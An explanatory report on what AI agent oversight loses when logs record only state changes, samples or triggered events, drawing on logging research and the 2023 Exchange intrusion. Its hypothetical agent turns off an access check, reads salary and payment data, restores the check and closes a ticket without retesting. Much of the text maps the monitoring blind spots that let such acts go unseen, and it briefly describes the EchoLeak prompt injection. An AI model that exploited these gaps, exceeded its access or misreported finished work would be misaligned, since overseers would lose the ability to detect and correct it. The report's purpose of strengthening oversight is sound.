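# What oversight misses when AI agent monitoring records only changes or sparse events

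## What an agent leaves to record, and three ways of recording less

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. The model takes in the situation, reasons about it and outputs an action for the surrounding software to carry out. The software returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Nobody watches most of this as it happens, so oversight relies on logs that people or other programs search for mistakes and misbehaviour. Complete logs are bulky and expensive to read, so operators often record only what changed, a random fraction of events, or events that meet some condition. Each method loses different information, some of it permanently.

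*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request moves through an LLM-enabled application. A user submits a task. The client, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, looks up the available tools and sends the model the task and the tool list. The model may consult documents or stored memory, then replies with a plan of tool calls. The client runs the tools and passes back the results, and this part can repeat many times before the model writes a final response. The model only produces text and affects the world through the client and the tools, so most logging happens there.

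A hypothetical software company uses an agent to fix faults that customers report. The agent makes 1,000 runs a day, each covering its work on one ticket from start to finish. Each run contains 100 actions, such as opening a file, editing it or querying a database, for a total of 100,000 actions a day. These figures are realistic. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts a single coding task at dozens of file reads and commands, and a workflow such as a loan application at hundreds of calls to other systems.

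### What one run produces

A run begins with prompts that contain the company's standing instructions and the text of the ticket. The model writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it acts. It issues tool calls, each with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as which file or which customer. The tools return results, such as the contents of a file or an error message. Some actions also make changes to outside systems that outlast the run. The run's trace is the ordered record of its inputs, reasoning, actions and results.

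The trace does not normally include activations, the numbers the neural network computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Activations exist briefly on the machine that runs the model, and a company that rents a model from a provider over the internet does not ordinarily receive them.

Such a company may not receive the chain of thought either. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models leave it off by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* similarly says that customers can opt in to a summary and see how many reasoning tokens the model used, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An operator who tries to log everything will therefore often record either a paraphrase of the reasoning or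 none of it.

### Capture, retention and review

Oversight can lose a fact about a run if the logger doesn't record it (capture), the operator doesn't keep it (retention), or the person or program examining the record misses it (review).

Suppose the company's agent queries the customer database and gets back forty people's payment details. Many tracing tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the entry for that query to give the type of operation and recommends that it name the tool. Recording the arguments, the result, the prompts and the model's replies is opt-in. On default settings, the company would have a record that its agent called the database tool at 10:14, but not of whose details came back. Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that "No field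 reveals an event that was never written," and the company could not recover the missing details from this record later.

Zhao also constructs a case of loss at retention. A firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email that carries an attachment. The agent's log names no approval for one such email, and the approval server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. An auditor cannot establish whether anyone approved the email, so the verdict is "undecidable".

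Records can also be altered after they are written. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) treats any record that the agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed. The usual remedy is a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits can be detected. A hash chain does not show whether an action was never logged, which is why Zhao tests completeness separately, against a record that the agent does not write.

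Loss at review is different because the operator can still go back to the record for as long as it lasts. In 2026, several AI developers searched their own logs and found misbehaviour that had gone unnoticed. So much goes unread because of its volume. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* estimates that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. If every run at the example company were that long, a day's traces would total 100 million tokens, or very roughly 75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read them.

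Programs do most of the reading instead, and they too skip things. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) recommends checking every run with automatic signals that take little compute, and using a language model as judge only for ambiguous runs. A run that raises none of the signals therefore never reaches the judge. The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, since it comes from one agent configuration, with correctness checks on 30 traces.

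### What current tools capture

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of current practice. It reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares sixteen approaches to logging by where each one records, what it records and how. The approaches commonly record inputs, outputs, context and figures such as timing and token counts. They less often record reasoning or the permissions under which the agent acted, because inputs and outputs pass through the software anyway, whereas a developer must deliberately expose the reasoning and tie each permission to the action it covers. Coverage of exchanges between agents is also patchy.

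Most of the sixteen approaches work from inside the agent's own software. A smaller group intercepts traffic from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. Outside interception catches activity that the internal logger misses, but it reveals little about the task that activity was part of. Only a few approaches combine the two. Analysts can try to fill the gaps afterwards. Watson, one of the surveyed systems, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. That reconstruction is an inference, and Wang and colleagues maintain that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence omitted during execution.

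*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a full logging schema that sorts entries into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds the agent's method calls, with their arguments, results and duration. The cognitive surface holds prompts, replies and any reasoning the model exposes. The contextual surface holds interactions with outside systems, including web addresses, database queries and counts of rows returned. Every entry has an identifier, a timestamp, its surface, and two more identifiers for its run and its step within that run.

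AgentTrace wraps each public method of the agent in code that writes one entry when the method starts and another when it finishes or fails. At the example company, with one method call per action, that would produce 200,000 operational entries a day.

Even this schema loses detail, because the wrapper stores only summaries of the arguments and the result, and the cognitive entries hold only excerpts. The forty customers' names may be lost, depending on how the summary handles a long result. AlSayyad and colleagues don't report measuring overhead or testing whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the entries, so AgentTrace is better evidence of what a designer thinks worth recording than of what an investigator can prove from a log.

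Most tools record less than developers are advised to capture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans that the agent rejected. A company that builds on a model rented from Anthropic or OpenAI cannot fully record the reasoning, because it never sees the raw version.

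### Why operators record less

OpenTelemetry's reasons for recording less are storage, regulation, and the need to keep user data away from staff who only maintain the system. Prompts and results often contain personal information, so a complete log is a privacy risk. For live systems, the same document suggests putting the content in separate storage with its own access rules and leaving a reference to it in the trace. This preserves the evidence, but the content must still be stored and access to it managed.

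Some records are left out for reasons other than storage. Anthropic presents omitting reasoning summaries mainly as a way to gain speed, because the visible answer starts to arrive sooner. Detailed links between records also take effort to keep, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) singles out provenance, the record of which earlier information fed into which later action, as the most expensive field to store and search at scale.

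Thinning can also look harmless when it removes information an investigator may need. *TraceLite* (2026) examined coding-agent runs and found that 41.75% of observations (the results tools return to the agent) overlapped with at least one other observation in the same run. The paper's aim, however, was to shorten what the agent must reread to continue. Opening a file a second time adds nothing to the agent's knowledge, but it may matter a great deal to an investigator asking why the agent went back.

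General advice on sampling needs similar care. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* recommends considering it at 1,000 or more traces per second and suggests that systems producing only tens of small traces per second may not need it. The example company produces about one trace every 86 seconds, so the number of traces gives it no reason to sample. Its reasons are the size of each trace and the cost of having a person or a machine read it.

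### Three ways of recording less

A delta-only log stores the differences between successive states of a system, but not the states themselves or the actions that led from one to the next. A sampled log keeps a fraction of actions or runs, usually chosen at random. An event-triggered log adds an entry only when a stated condition, the trigger, is met.

The table applies each method to one shortened run at the example company. The delta-only log compares the company's systems at the start and end of the run. The sampled log keeps each action with probability one in ten, and its column shows one possible draw. The trigger is an error, or a query that returns more than 100 rows.

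| | Action and result | Delta-only | Sampled | Event-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the ticket: invoice totals are off by a cent | lost | lost | lost |
| 2 | Opens the invoice code | lost | kept | lost |
| 3 | Opens a file of staff salaries, which the task does not require | lost | lost | lost |
| 4 | Turns off the access check on the customer database | lost | lost | lost |
| 5 | Queries the database: 40 customers' payment details | lost | lost | lost |
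| 6 | Turns the access check back on | lost | lost | lost |
| 7 | Edits the invoice code | net change only | lost | lost |
| 8 | Runs the tests: one fails | lost | lost | kept |
| 9 | Edits the invoice code again | net change only | lost | lost |
| 10 | Closes the ticket as fixed | kept | lost | lost |

A reviewer with the delta-only log sees a small change to the invoice code and a closed ticket, as they would after a good run. Lines 4 and 6 are missing because their changes cancel out. Comparing states after every action would reveal those two lines, but not lines 3 and 5, because reading changes nothing.

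The sampled log happened to include a harmless file. Another draw would have about a 34% chance of keeping at least one of lines 3 to 6. The company could instead sample whole runs, keeping 100 complete runs a day and nothing from the other 900. OpenTelemetry calls this head sampling when the logger decides at the start of each run whether to keep it.

The event-triggered log holds only the failed test, which is a routine event in software work. It omits the database query because the query returned 40 rows, below the threshold of 100. A trigger can save more than the event that sets it off, though. In tail sampling, the logger waits until the run is over and then keeps or discards all of it. It might, for example, keep every run that contains an error. Under that rule the logger would have kept lines 3 to 6, but only because a test happened to fail.

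### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Whether a thinned log is good enough depends on what the company hopes to find in it. Six kinds of misbehaviour make useful tests because they leave very different traces. The misbehaviour may come from a misread instruction, text that an attacker planted in a web page, or an aim of the model's own, but the problem of recording it is much the same.

1. One serious act. The agent deletes the live customer database.
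2. Many small acts. The agent copies five customers' details in every run. No single query comes near the trigger, yet the total reaches 5,000 records a day.
3. Slow drift. The agent runs slightly fewer tests each week, until after some months it runs hardly any. No one week looks odd beside the week before.
4. Reading without changing anything. The agent opens the salary file, as in line 3.
5. Failing to do a duty. Company rules require every test to pass before a ticket closes. After its last edit, in line 9, the agent never ran the tests again. There is no entry for an action that did not happen, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there and be sure that the log would have held it.
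6. A change later undone. The agent switches off the access check and restores it, as in lines 4 and 6.

Three quantities describe how well any alarm built on these records performs. One is detection delay, the time from the start of the misbehaviour to the alarm. If the agent starts copying customer records on Monday morning and the alarm comes on Thursday morning, the delay is three days. In that time, the agent completes 3,000 runs and copies 15,000 customer records.

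The false alarm rate is how often the alarm fires when nothing is wrong, and the base rate is the share of all runs or actions that are misbehaviour. The two have to be read together. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs a day and one is bad, and the alarm always catches the bad run but also fires on 1% of good ones. Staff then face about eleven alarms a day, ten of them false, so a reviewer who opens an alarm at random will find nothing wrong about 91% of the time.

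## Recording only changes of state

A delta-only log starts from a snapshot, a full copy of the system's state at one moment. To reconstruct the state at a later time, an investigator loads the snapshot and applies the logged differences in order up to that time, a process called replay. Most of a company's data stays the same from hour to hour, so the differences take up far less space than repeated copies would.

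Suppose the example company logs changes to the list of accounts that may open its customer database. The midnight snapshot lists Ana and Ben. An administrator adds the agent's account at 10:00, removes Ben at 11:00 and adds Carla at noon. Applying all three changes to the snapshot in order gives the correct list for the afternoon, which is Ana, Carla and the agent.

If the logger loses the 10:00 entry, replay gives only Ana and Carla. Every list that an investigator rebuilds for the rest of the day will omit the agent's account, even though the later entries are accurate. The next midnight snapshot ends the error, because replay can start from there. If the company also replays the day's differences and compares the result with the new snapshot, it can detect the loss. The agent's account will appear only in the snapshot, though nothing will show when it gained access. If the administrator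 had removed the account before midnight, and the logger had lost that entry too, the two lists would match.

The damage depends partly on how the logger records a change. An earlier error carries forward if the logger records only the size of the change, such as a $10 increase in a refund limit, but not if it records the full new value, such as a limit of $50.

More frequent snapshots limit the harm by shortening the chain. Suppose 10,000 of the agent's 100,000 daily actions change something, and the logger loses one difference in 10,000 at random. With one snapshot a day, the chance that the day's chain is intact is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. With hourly snapshots, each chain has about 417 differences and a 96% chance of being intact, but the company must store 24 full copies a day. Numbering the entries is easy to add and exposes a loss at once, although it does not recover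 the lost content.

### Two ways to find a difference

A logger can record each change as it happens, or it can compare two snapshots and record what differs. Database engineers call both methods change data capture. In the first, a program reads the transaction log, where the database records each insertion, update and deletion. In the second, a program copies a table at intervals and compares each copy with the previous one.

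Suppose the agent raises a customer's credit limit from $500 to $5,000 at 10:10 and restores it at 10:40. The transaction log records both changes and their times, but a comparison of the 10:00 and 11:00 copies shows no change. If the agent had instead lowered the limit to $600 at 10:40, the comparison would show only an increase from $500 to $600.

Neither method records a query that only reads. Capture from the transaction log also normally passes on only committed changes, so if the database cancels an agent's change for breaking a rule, the stream of changes has no record of the attempt.

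### The chance of seeing a short-lived change

If snapshots are taken every T minutes, a change that lasts d minutes appears only if a snapshot is taken while it is in force. When d is shorter than T and the change is equally likely to start at any point between two snapshots, its chance of appearing is d/T, because it must start in the last d minutes before the next snapshot. For example, a three-minute change has a 3/60, or 5%, chance of appearing in hourly snapshots. A change that lasts at least T minutes always appears.

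If the agent switches off the access check for three minutes once a day, at times unrelated to the hourly snapshots, the company has about a 51% chance of seeing it at least once in two weeks. The first sighting takes 20 days on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing any given three-minute change, the company would need a snapshot about every three minutes and nine seconds, or 456 a day. Software can also make much shorter changes, and an hourly snapshot has only a 1 in 360 chance of catching one that lasts ten seconds.

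The formula fails when the timing of the change is tied to that of the snapshots. Snapshots taken on the hour never catch a job that starts at ten past each hour and finishes three minutes later. Snapshots taken at random times can catch it, but the chance is only about d/T.

Experimental results for Vigilare, a monitor that Hyungon Moon and colleagues first presented in 2012, fit the formula well. Vigilare protects the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the rest of the machine. Earlier monitors copied the kernel's memory at intervals and looked for tampering. Vigilare instead uses separate hardware on the memory bus, which carries data to and from memory, to check each write as it passes.

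For comparison, *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) describes a snapshot monitor built from the same hardware. The monitor copied about one megabyte of kernel memory at a set interval, computed a fingerprint of the copy and compared it with that of an untouched kernel. In each test, a program altered a table in the kernel 500 times, restoring it each time after a fixed delay of between 10 milliseconds and one second.

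Vigilare detected every change. With snapshots every second, the snapshot monitor found about half of the changes that lasted 500 milliseconds and no more than 5% of those under 50 milliseconds, close to the predicted d/T. Snapshots every 50 milliseconds found every change that lasted longer than that, but they slowed the machine by 17.5% on average in a test of memory speed. One-second snapshots slowed it by about 0.5%. Vigilare caused no discernible slowdown because its own hardware copied the traffic.

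The researchers ran these tests on a small embedded computer, against tampering they wrote themselves. Faster hardware would reduce the overhead of frequent snapshots but would not change the relation between d and T. A more important limit is that Vigilare monitored parts of the kernel that should never change in normal use, so it could simply count any write there as an attack. When Moon tested a version of Vigilare against tampering with data that the kernel routinely changes, it missed the tampering.

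Most of what an agent changes is like that second kind of data, since its job is to change files. Continuous recording ensures that an entry exists, but someone must still recognise that the entry shows misbehaviour. A few things at the example company resemble Vigilare's protected memory, such as the access check, the list of database accounts and the logger's own settings. An agent fixing invoices has no reason to touch any of them, so the company could record changes to them continuously and raise an alarm at each one.

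### Reading leaves no difference

Even Vigilare's alarm responded only to writes, so a program that copied secrets out of memory without altering anything would not have set it off. The same gap in monitoring reads mattered in 2023, when intruders read the email of senior US officials.

The fullest account comes from *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the panel links to the Chinese government, had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. The group used the key to forge the digital passes that identify users to Microsoft's mail service. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Downloading a message leaves the original in place,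 so comparing the mailboxes before and after would not have revealed the theft.

The State Department noticed odd activity on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule written by its security staff, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to messages. According to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, the activity stood out because an application that did not normally open the department's mailboxes was opening them. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have shown the intrusion. CISA later re-enacted the downloads and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed.

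At the time, Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any of the other victims had one. Microsoft switched the log on for victims once it had identified them, but it could not supply entries for earlier weeks. Microsoft first told one of these victims, the Commerce Department, that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, and later supplied records that dated the first access to 6 June. Commerce could not make a full assessment of its own because Microsoft had never collected the detailed log for the department's mailboxes.

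Organisations also had to examine the log, and the Board heard that few did so in detail because of its volume. The State Department's rules came from three years of work on unusual mailbox access. One of them, Big Yellow Taxi, had raised false alarms before, and the department's staff rated the June alert as a moderate event, but they investigated it anyway.

The same problem was more serious for the signing key. Copying the key left the original in place, and Microsoft had no logs showing how or when it was stolen. Nine months after the discovery, the company was still investigating 46 hypotheses. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires.

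### What Microsoft changed

In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers on its standard audit service would get detailed logs of email access, and more than 30 other kinds of log, at no extra cost. It also doubled these customers' default retention period from 90 to 180 days. The rollout ran from September 2023 to June 2024, according to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025). The Board wanted the whole industry to go further and adopt a minimum standard under which customers could see a log of any access to their business data, including access by the cloud company itself, at no extra cost.

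Even the expanded log omits some detail. When a desktop mail program downloads a folder, the log holds one entry for the folder and does not list the messages. It groups openings of individual messages into two-minute batches. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system also drops repeat entries for the same message within an hour. CISA's January 2025 description says that a mailbox generating more than 1,000 entries in a day could trigger a 24-hour pause in recording. Fewer than 1% of mailboxes reached that limit, so CISA suggested treating a pause as a possible sign of misuse. Recording of users' search text, which can reveal what an intruder was looking for, remained off by default.

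After an intruder downloads a mail folder, they can read the messages offline, where no mailbox log can record it. Microsoft therefore advises investigators to assume that the intruder has everything in the folder. Similarly, when an agent opens a file, the contents become part of the text that the model works from, and the model can use them many steps later without opening the file again. A log of reads can show when the agent obtained the information, but not which later action relied on it.

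### What a diff leaves out of an agent's run

A developer who reviews a coding agent's work usually starts with the diff, a list of the lines the agent added and removed. The diff records the result well, so someone who wants to know whether the code is now correct may need little else.

Many teams also keep a commit history, a series of saved versions of the project. Git, the most widely used program for this, stores each commit as a snapshot and works out the differences on request. The history therefore shows only what changed between commits, and whoever makes the commits, often the agent, decides when to save. Edits that the agent makes and reverses between two commits do not appear, nor do changes outside the project's folder, such as those to a database or a cloud account. A company can record more of the agent's edits by having the surrounding software save a version after every action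 that edits a file.

The table compares the two kinds of delta-only log on five events at the example company.

| Event | Each change logged as it happens | Hourly snapshots compared | Other record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the customer database | shown, with the time | shown, to within an hour | none |
| The agent turns off the access check for three minutes | shown | 5% chance | none if changes are logged as they happen |
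| The agent reads 40 customers' payment details | not shown | not shown | log of reads |
| The database refuses the agent's request to delete a table | not shown | not shown | log of refused requests |
| The agent closes a ticket without running the tests again | only the closure | only the closure | test results, kept by the test system |

An agent's reads are easier to record than those of a person using a mail program, because most of what the agent reads comes back as the result of a tool call. The client already handles that result, so it can record the file or query, the time and a fingerprint of the contents. At 200 bytes an entry, logging all 100,000 actions this way would take 20 megabytes a day. But a single tool call can run a script that opens a thousand files. The client may then record only the script's name, and the company would need the operating system's record of which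 files the script opened.

A log of reads also makes a delta-only log more useful. Suppose the company has recorded the exact query the agent sent at 10:14, but not the answer. If the chain of differences is intact, an investigator can rebuild the database as it stood at 10:14, run the query on that copy and learn which forty customers' details it returned. Without the query, the rebuilt database shows only what the agent could have read.

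Recognising a suspicious read is harder than recording it. The State Department's rule worked because the intruders came in through an unusual application. The example company's agent would open the salary file under its own account, with the tool it uses for every other file, so a rule about unusual applications would not flag the read. To recognise it as suspicious, the reviewer needs to know that the task was to fix an invoice total, which does not require salary data.

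A log that records only changes of state misses refused requests, so these need to be recorded separately. If an agent asks to delete a table and the database refuses, the state is the same before and after, and nothing is logged. Yet the refusal may be the earliest warning that the agent is going beyond its task, and it matters to an investigator who later finds that the agent reached the same table by another route. The system that refuses a request is the best place to record the refusal, since it has the details of who asked and for what. Most refusals will be innocent, because agents often mistype a path or use an expired password, so an alarm on every one would fire far too often. Keeping the entries takes few resources and lets an investigator judge later whether a refusal was innocent.

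Skipped duties are even harder to detect. Running a test suite often changes nothing that a delta-only log covers, so the log can look the same whether or not the agent tested its work. The company can fix this by making the duty produce a change that the log records. The test system, which the agent cannot edit, records each result with the exact version of the code tested. The ticket system then blocks a ticket from closing unless there is a passing result for the final version. In the run from the earlier table, the agent edited the code after its last test, so the only result on file would be for the older version, and the ticket would stay open.

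## Discarding log entries judged redundant

The operating system's audit log can show which files an agent's script opened. It has an entry for each time a process (a running program) reads or writes a file, uses a network connection or starts another process. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) cites log growth of about 1 gigabyte a day for a workstation and 3 to 33 gigabytes a day for a web server. Much of this data is repetitive, so researchers have developed ways to delete the entries that an investigator should not need.

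### Tracing causes through a log

Each log entry records a process, the thing it acted on, the type of action and the time. Investigators join the entries into a provenance graph. Its points are processes, files and connections, and its arrows show which way information could have moved. A read is drawn as an arrow from the file to the process, and a write as an arrow from the process to the file. They run a backward trace from something suspicious, following the arrows in reverse to find its cause, and then a forward trace from the cause to find everything it may have affected. Both traces must take the order of events into account, because a process cannot pass on information it has not yet received.

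Suppose the example company finds that its agent sent data to an unknown address at 10:04. The log holds five relevant entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | A program called helper receives data from an unfamiliar website |
| 10:01 | The agent's process reads settings.txt |
| 10:02 | helper writes to settings.txt |
| 10:03 | The agent's process reads settings.txt |
| 10:04 | The agent's process sends data to the unknown address |

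The backward trace runs from the unknown address to the agent's process, through the 10:03 read to settings.txt, and then to helper and the website. The investigator can now infer that something from the website probably changed the agent's settings.

The entries for 10:01 and 10:03 look like duplicates. If the company deletes the later one, the only remaining read is from before helper changed the file. The trace then stops at settings.txt and misses helper and the website, although both of helper's entries are still in the log. Deleting the 10:01 entry would not have affected this trace. A safe reduction method therefore has to account for what happened between two similar entries as well as the entries themselves.

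### Three reduction methods

*LogGC* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) prunes logs in much the same way that programs free unused memory. It starts with the processes and files that still exist and reads the log from the newest entry to the oldest. It keeps any entry that wrote to a surviving file or started a surviving process, and marks the process responsible. It also keeps the marked process's earlier reads, marks the files that process read, and looks for whatever wrote to them. It deletes all other entries, leaving only the history of what still exists.

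However, an intruder's most harmful act may leave nothing behind, as when malicious code deletes an important file and then itself. Lee and colleagues therefore also keep the log entries for deletions and for the events that led to them. They make an exception for temporary files, which a single process creates, uses and deletes. These made up 80% of the deleted files in their sample, so keeping their entries would have undone much of the reduction in log size.

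LogGC cut the number of entries by a factor of 14 on five users' machines and by a factor of 37 on a test web server. Those figures depend on modifying programs such as browsers and databases to report their activity in finer detail, and on dropping entries that duplicate a program's own log. The basic version removed only 14% of entries on the users' machines and almost none on the server.

It is unclear whether LogGC keeps records of data sent over a network. Lee and colleagues say it keeps activity that sent data out. Michael and colleagues warn that it may delete evidence of theft, because a connection stops existing once it closes. If the basic algorithm is applied literally to the five entries above after the agent's process has ended, it keeps only helper's two entries, because only settings.txt still exists. It deletes the entry for the agent's message to the unknown address. A company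 that uses this method should test whether its own version keeps such entries.

*High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to merge entries instead. Two entries can merge if they record the same type of action between the same two things and no information reached the source or left the destination in between. The merged entry covers the period from the first to the last. In the example, helper's write reached settings.txt between the two reads, so the reads stay separate. If helper had written to the file at 9:59 instead, the reads would have merged into one entry covering 10:01 to 10:03.

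Under this rule, tracing backward or forward from any event leads to the same processes, files and connections as before merging. In a month of logs from 31 machines, merging reduced the data by a factor of 2.27 on average. The factor was 3.4 for web browsers on Linux and 1.3 for databases.

Xu and colleagues also tested a cruder rule that merges all similar entries within ten seconds. It introduced false connections in 2,778 of 20,000 backward traces, while the careful rule introduced none. A merged entry covers a longer period, so an event in the middle of that period can look like the cause of something it came too late to affect. An investigator could then blame the wrong program. A compromise that relaxes the careful rule only for processes producing bursts of activity caused false connections in 45 traces and raised the average reduction to 3.33.

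The method that Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018) present in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* discards more entries by looking at the wider graph. It keeps an entry only if the entry would give the destination a new possible cause. Suppose a process alternates between reading file A and writing to file B, fifty times each, and nothing else touches either file. Xu and colleagues' rule keeps all 100 entries, because there is always a write between two reads and a read between two writes. Hossain and colleagues' method keeps one read and one write, since these are enough to link A to B.

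The method has two versions. Full dependence preserves the results of backward traces from anything at any time, and of forward traces from any moment when something could have been compromised. Source dependence preserves only the links back to original sources, such as outside connections and files that existed before logging began. This is enough for the usual investigation, which traces back to the point of entry and then forward from it.

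Full dependence reduced the number of log entries by a factor of 7 on average, and source dependence by 9.2, in logs from three laboratory servers and two desktops used in attack exercises. Merging entries by Xu and colleagues' rule reduced the same logs by a factor of 1.8. When five simulated attacks were traced, the full and reduced logs led to the same processes, files and connections.

### What a reduced log can still prove

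The designers of these methods tested them mainly by checking whether an investigator could still solve particular attacks. Michael and colleagues instead measured how much evidence survived, using three scores:

- The lossless score is the share of all entries that remain. It suits cases where any entry might matter, such as when an intruder passes information through the timing of ordinary actions.
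- The causality-preserving score counts only entries that record a distinct flow of information, as defined by a rule based on Xu and colleagues' work.
- The attack-preserving score narrows this to entries that belong to the attack and do not also occur in normal activity.

They rebuilt the methods from their published descriptions, using the basic version of LogGC, and applied them to logs of six known attacks. They measured the savings separately on a larger set of logs from an attack exercise.

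| Method | Reduction reported by its designers | Reduction in Michael and colleagues' test | Attack-specific entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogGC | 14 to 37 times, with modified programs | 1.6 times | 96–99% |
| Merging (Xu and colleagues) | 2.27 times | 1.3 times | 100% |
| Full dependence (Hossain and colleagues) | 7 times | 6.6 times | 7–94%, both versions together |
| Source dependence (Hossain and colleagues) | 9.2 times | 11.2 times | 7–94%, both versions together |

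The last two rows are compatible with Hossain and colleagues' finding that traces gave the same results on full and reduced logs, because the two tests measure different things. In the example of files A and B, the reduced log keeps 2 of 100 entries and scores 2% for causality, but a trace from B still leads to A. The low score shows how much detail was lost, so it doesn't measure the chance of solving the case. It also favours Xu and colleagues' method, because the score's definition comes from that method's rule. The test included only six attacks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

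The lost detail is mostly how often and when something happened. A process that copied customer records fifty times can look the same as one that copied them once, which matters if the harm comes from many small acts. The order of events can also be lost. Suppose the agent edits the invoice code, starts the tests, and edits the code again before reading the results. The second edit creates no new link between the agent and the file, so Hossain and colleagues' method can discard it. In the log, the agent would then appear to have tested its final version. Xu and colleagues' rule would keep both edits, because the tests read the file between them.

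Michael and colleagues propose LogApprox, a method that shrinks records of routine file activity and leaves records of unusual activity unchanged. It learns patterns in the names of files each process uses, replaces similar names with a single pattern and then merges the resulting duplicates. It kept every attack-specific entry in the six tests and reduced two larger logs by factors of 2.87 and 1.72.

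The approach assumes that misbehaviour looks different from normal work, which is less likely to be true of an agent than of an intruder. If the example company kept each customer's details in a separate file, with names such as customer_1041.json and customer_2387.json, LogApprox could replace all the names with one pattern. The log would show that the agent had opened customer files, but not whose or how many.

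### Entries lost by accident or deleted too soon

Unlike a reduction method, which deletes entries according to a rule, an overloaded recorder loses whatever arrives when it has no room. According to the documentation for *go-audit*, an open-source recorder for Linux, one error message appears when the system generates data faster than the recorder can receive it. The suggested remedies are to enlarge the buffer that holds entries waiting for the recorder and to reduce the amount of data.

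Suppose a recorder can process 5,000 entries a second and its buffer holds 10,000. A script run by the agent produces 20,000 entries a second for three seconds, or 60,000 in all. The recorder processes 15,000 during the burst and 10,000 more wait in the buffer, so it loses the other 35,000. The buffer fills after two-thirds of a second, and from then on the recorder loses three out of every four entries. The loss falls entirely in the minute when the agent was busiest, though it would look negligible averaged over a day. If the missing entries include one like the 10:03 read, a trace will stop short with no sign that anything is missing.

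Serial numbers would reveal the gap if the reduction keeps them. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes a method that replaces repeated sequences of entries with templates. An investigator can later rebuild nearly all of each entry, but not its serial number or exact time. The company should therefore check for gaps before it reduces a log, and record how many entries were lost and when.

Complete logs also have a weakness, because operators delete them sooner. Michael and colleagues note that organisations often delete audit logs within days. Xu and colleagues cite an industry figure that intruders in long-running attacks went unnoticed for an average of 188 days in 2014. If the example company can store 30 days of full logs, and storage shrinks in proportion to the number of entries, a reduction factor of 2.27 would let it keep 68 days and a factor of 7 would let it keep 210. For an intrusion discovered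 after six months, a log with 7% of the attack's entries is more useful than a complete log that has already been deleted.

AI developers also delete records on a schedule. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The longer period helped only if Anthropic detected the violation within the first 30 days. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

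### What agent investigators need

Most research on audit logs is about how to filter existing records, and *When is logging sufficient* (2025) finds little specific guidance on what to record. Ezell and colleagues offer such guidance for agents. They trace incidents to three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Investigators need different records to test for each kind.

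One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. To establish why it complied, investigators would need the text of the email, the prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. An operating-system log could show at most that a process had read the mailbox and opened a connection.

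The table compares the main items on Ezell and colleagues' list with what the reduction methods preserve.

| What investigators need | What happens to it in a reduced audit log |
|---|---|
| Prompts, retrieved text and tool results | The audit log does not hold the text |
| The model's reasoning | The audit log does not hold it |
| The agent's actions, with times | Links between items mostly survive, but repeats and exact times may not |
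| Attempted actions and errors | No guarantee, because a refused attempt moves no information |
| A tool's state before, during and after use | Some changes survive as entries, without the contents |
| Model version, settings and history of changes | The company must keep these separately |

Most of these gaps exist before any reduction, so the company needs the agent's trace as well as the audit log. If it shrinks the trace by the same methods, it may not get the same savings or guarantees, because Lee, Xu, Hossain, Michael and their colleagues all tested them on operating-system logs of ordinary programs.

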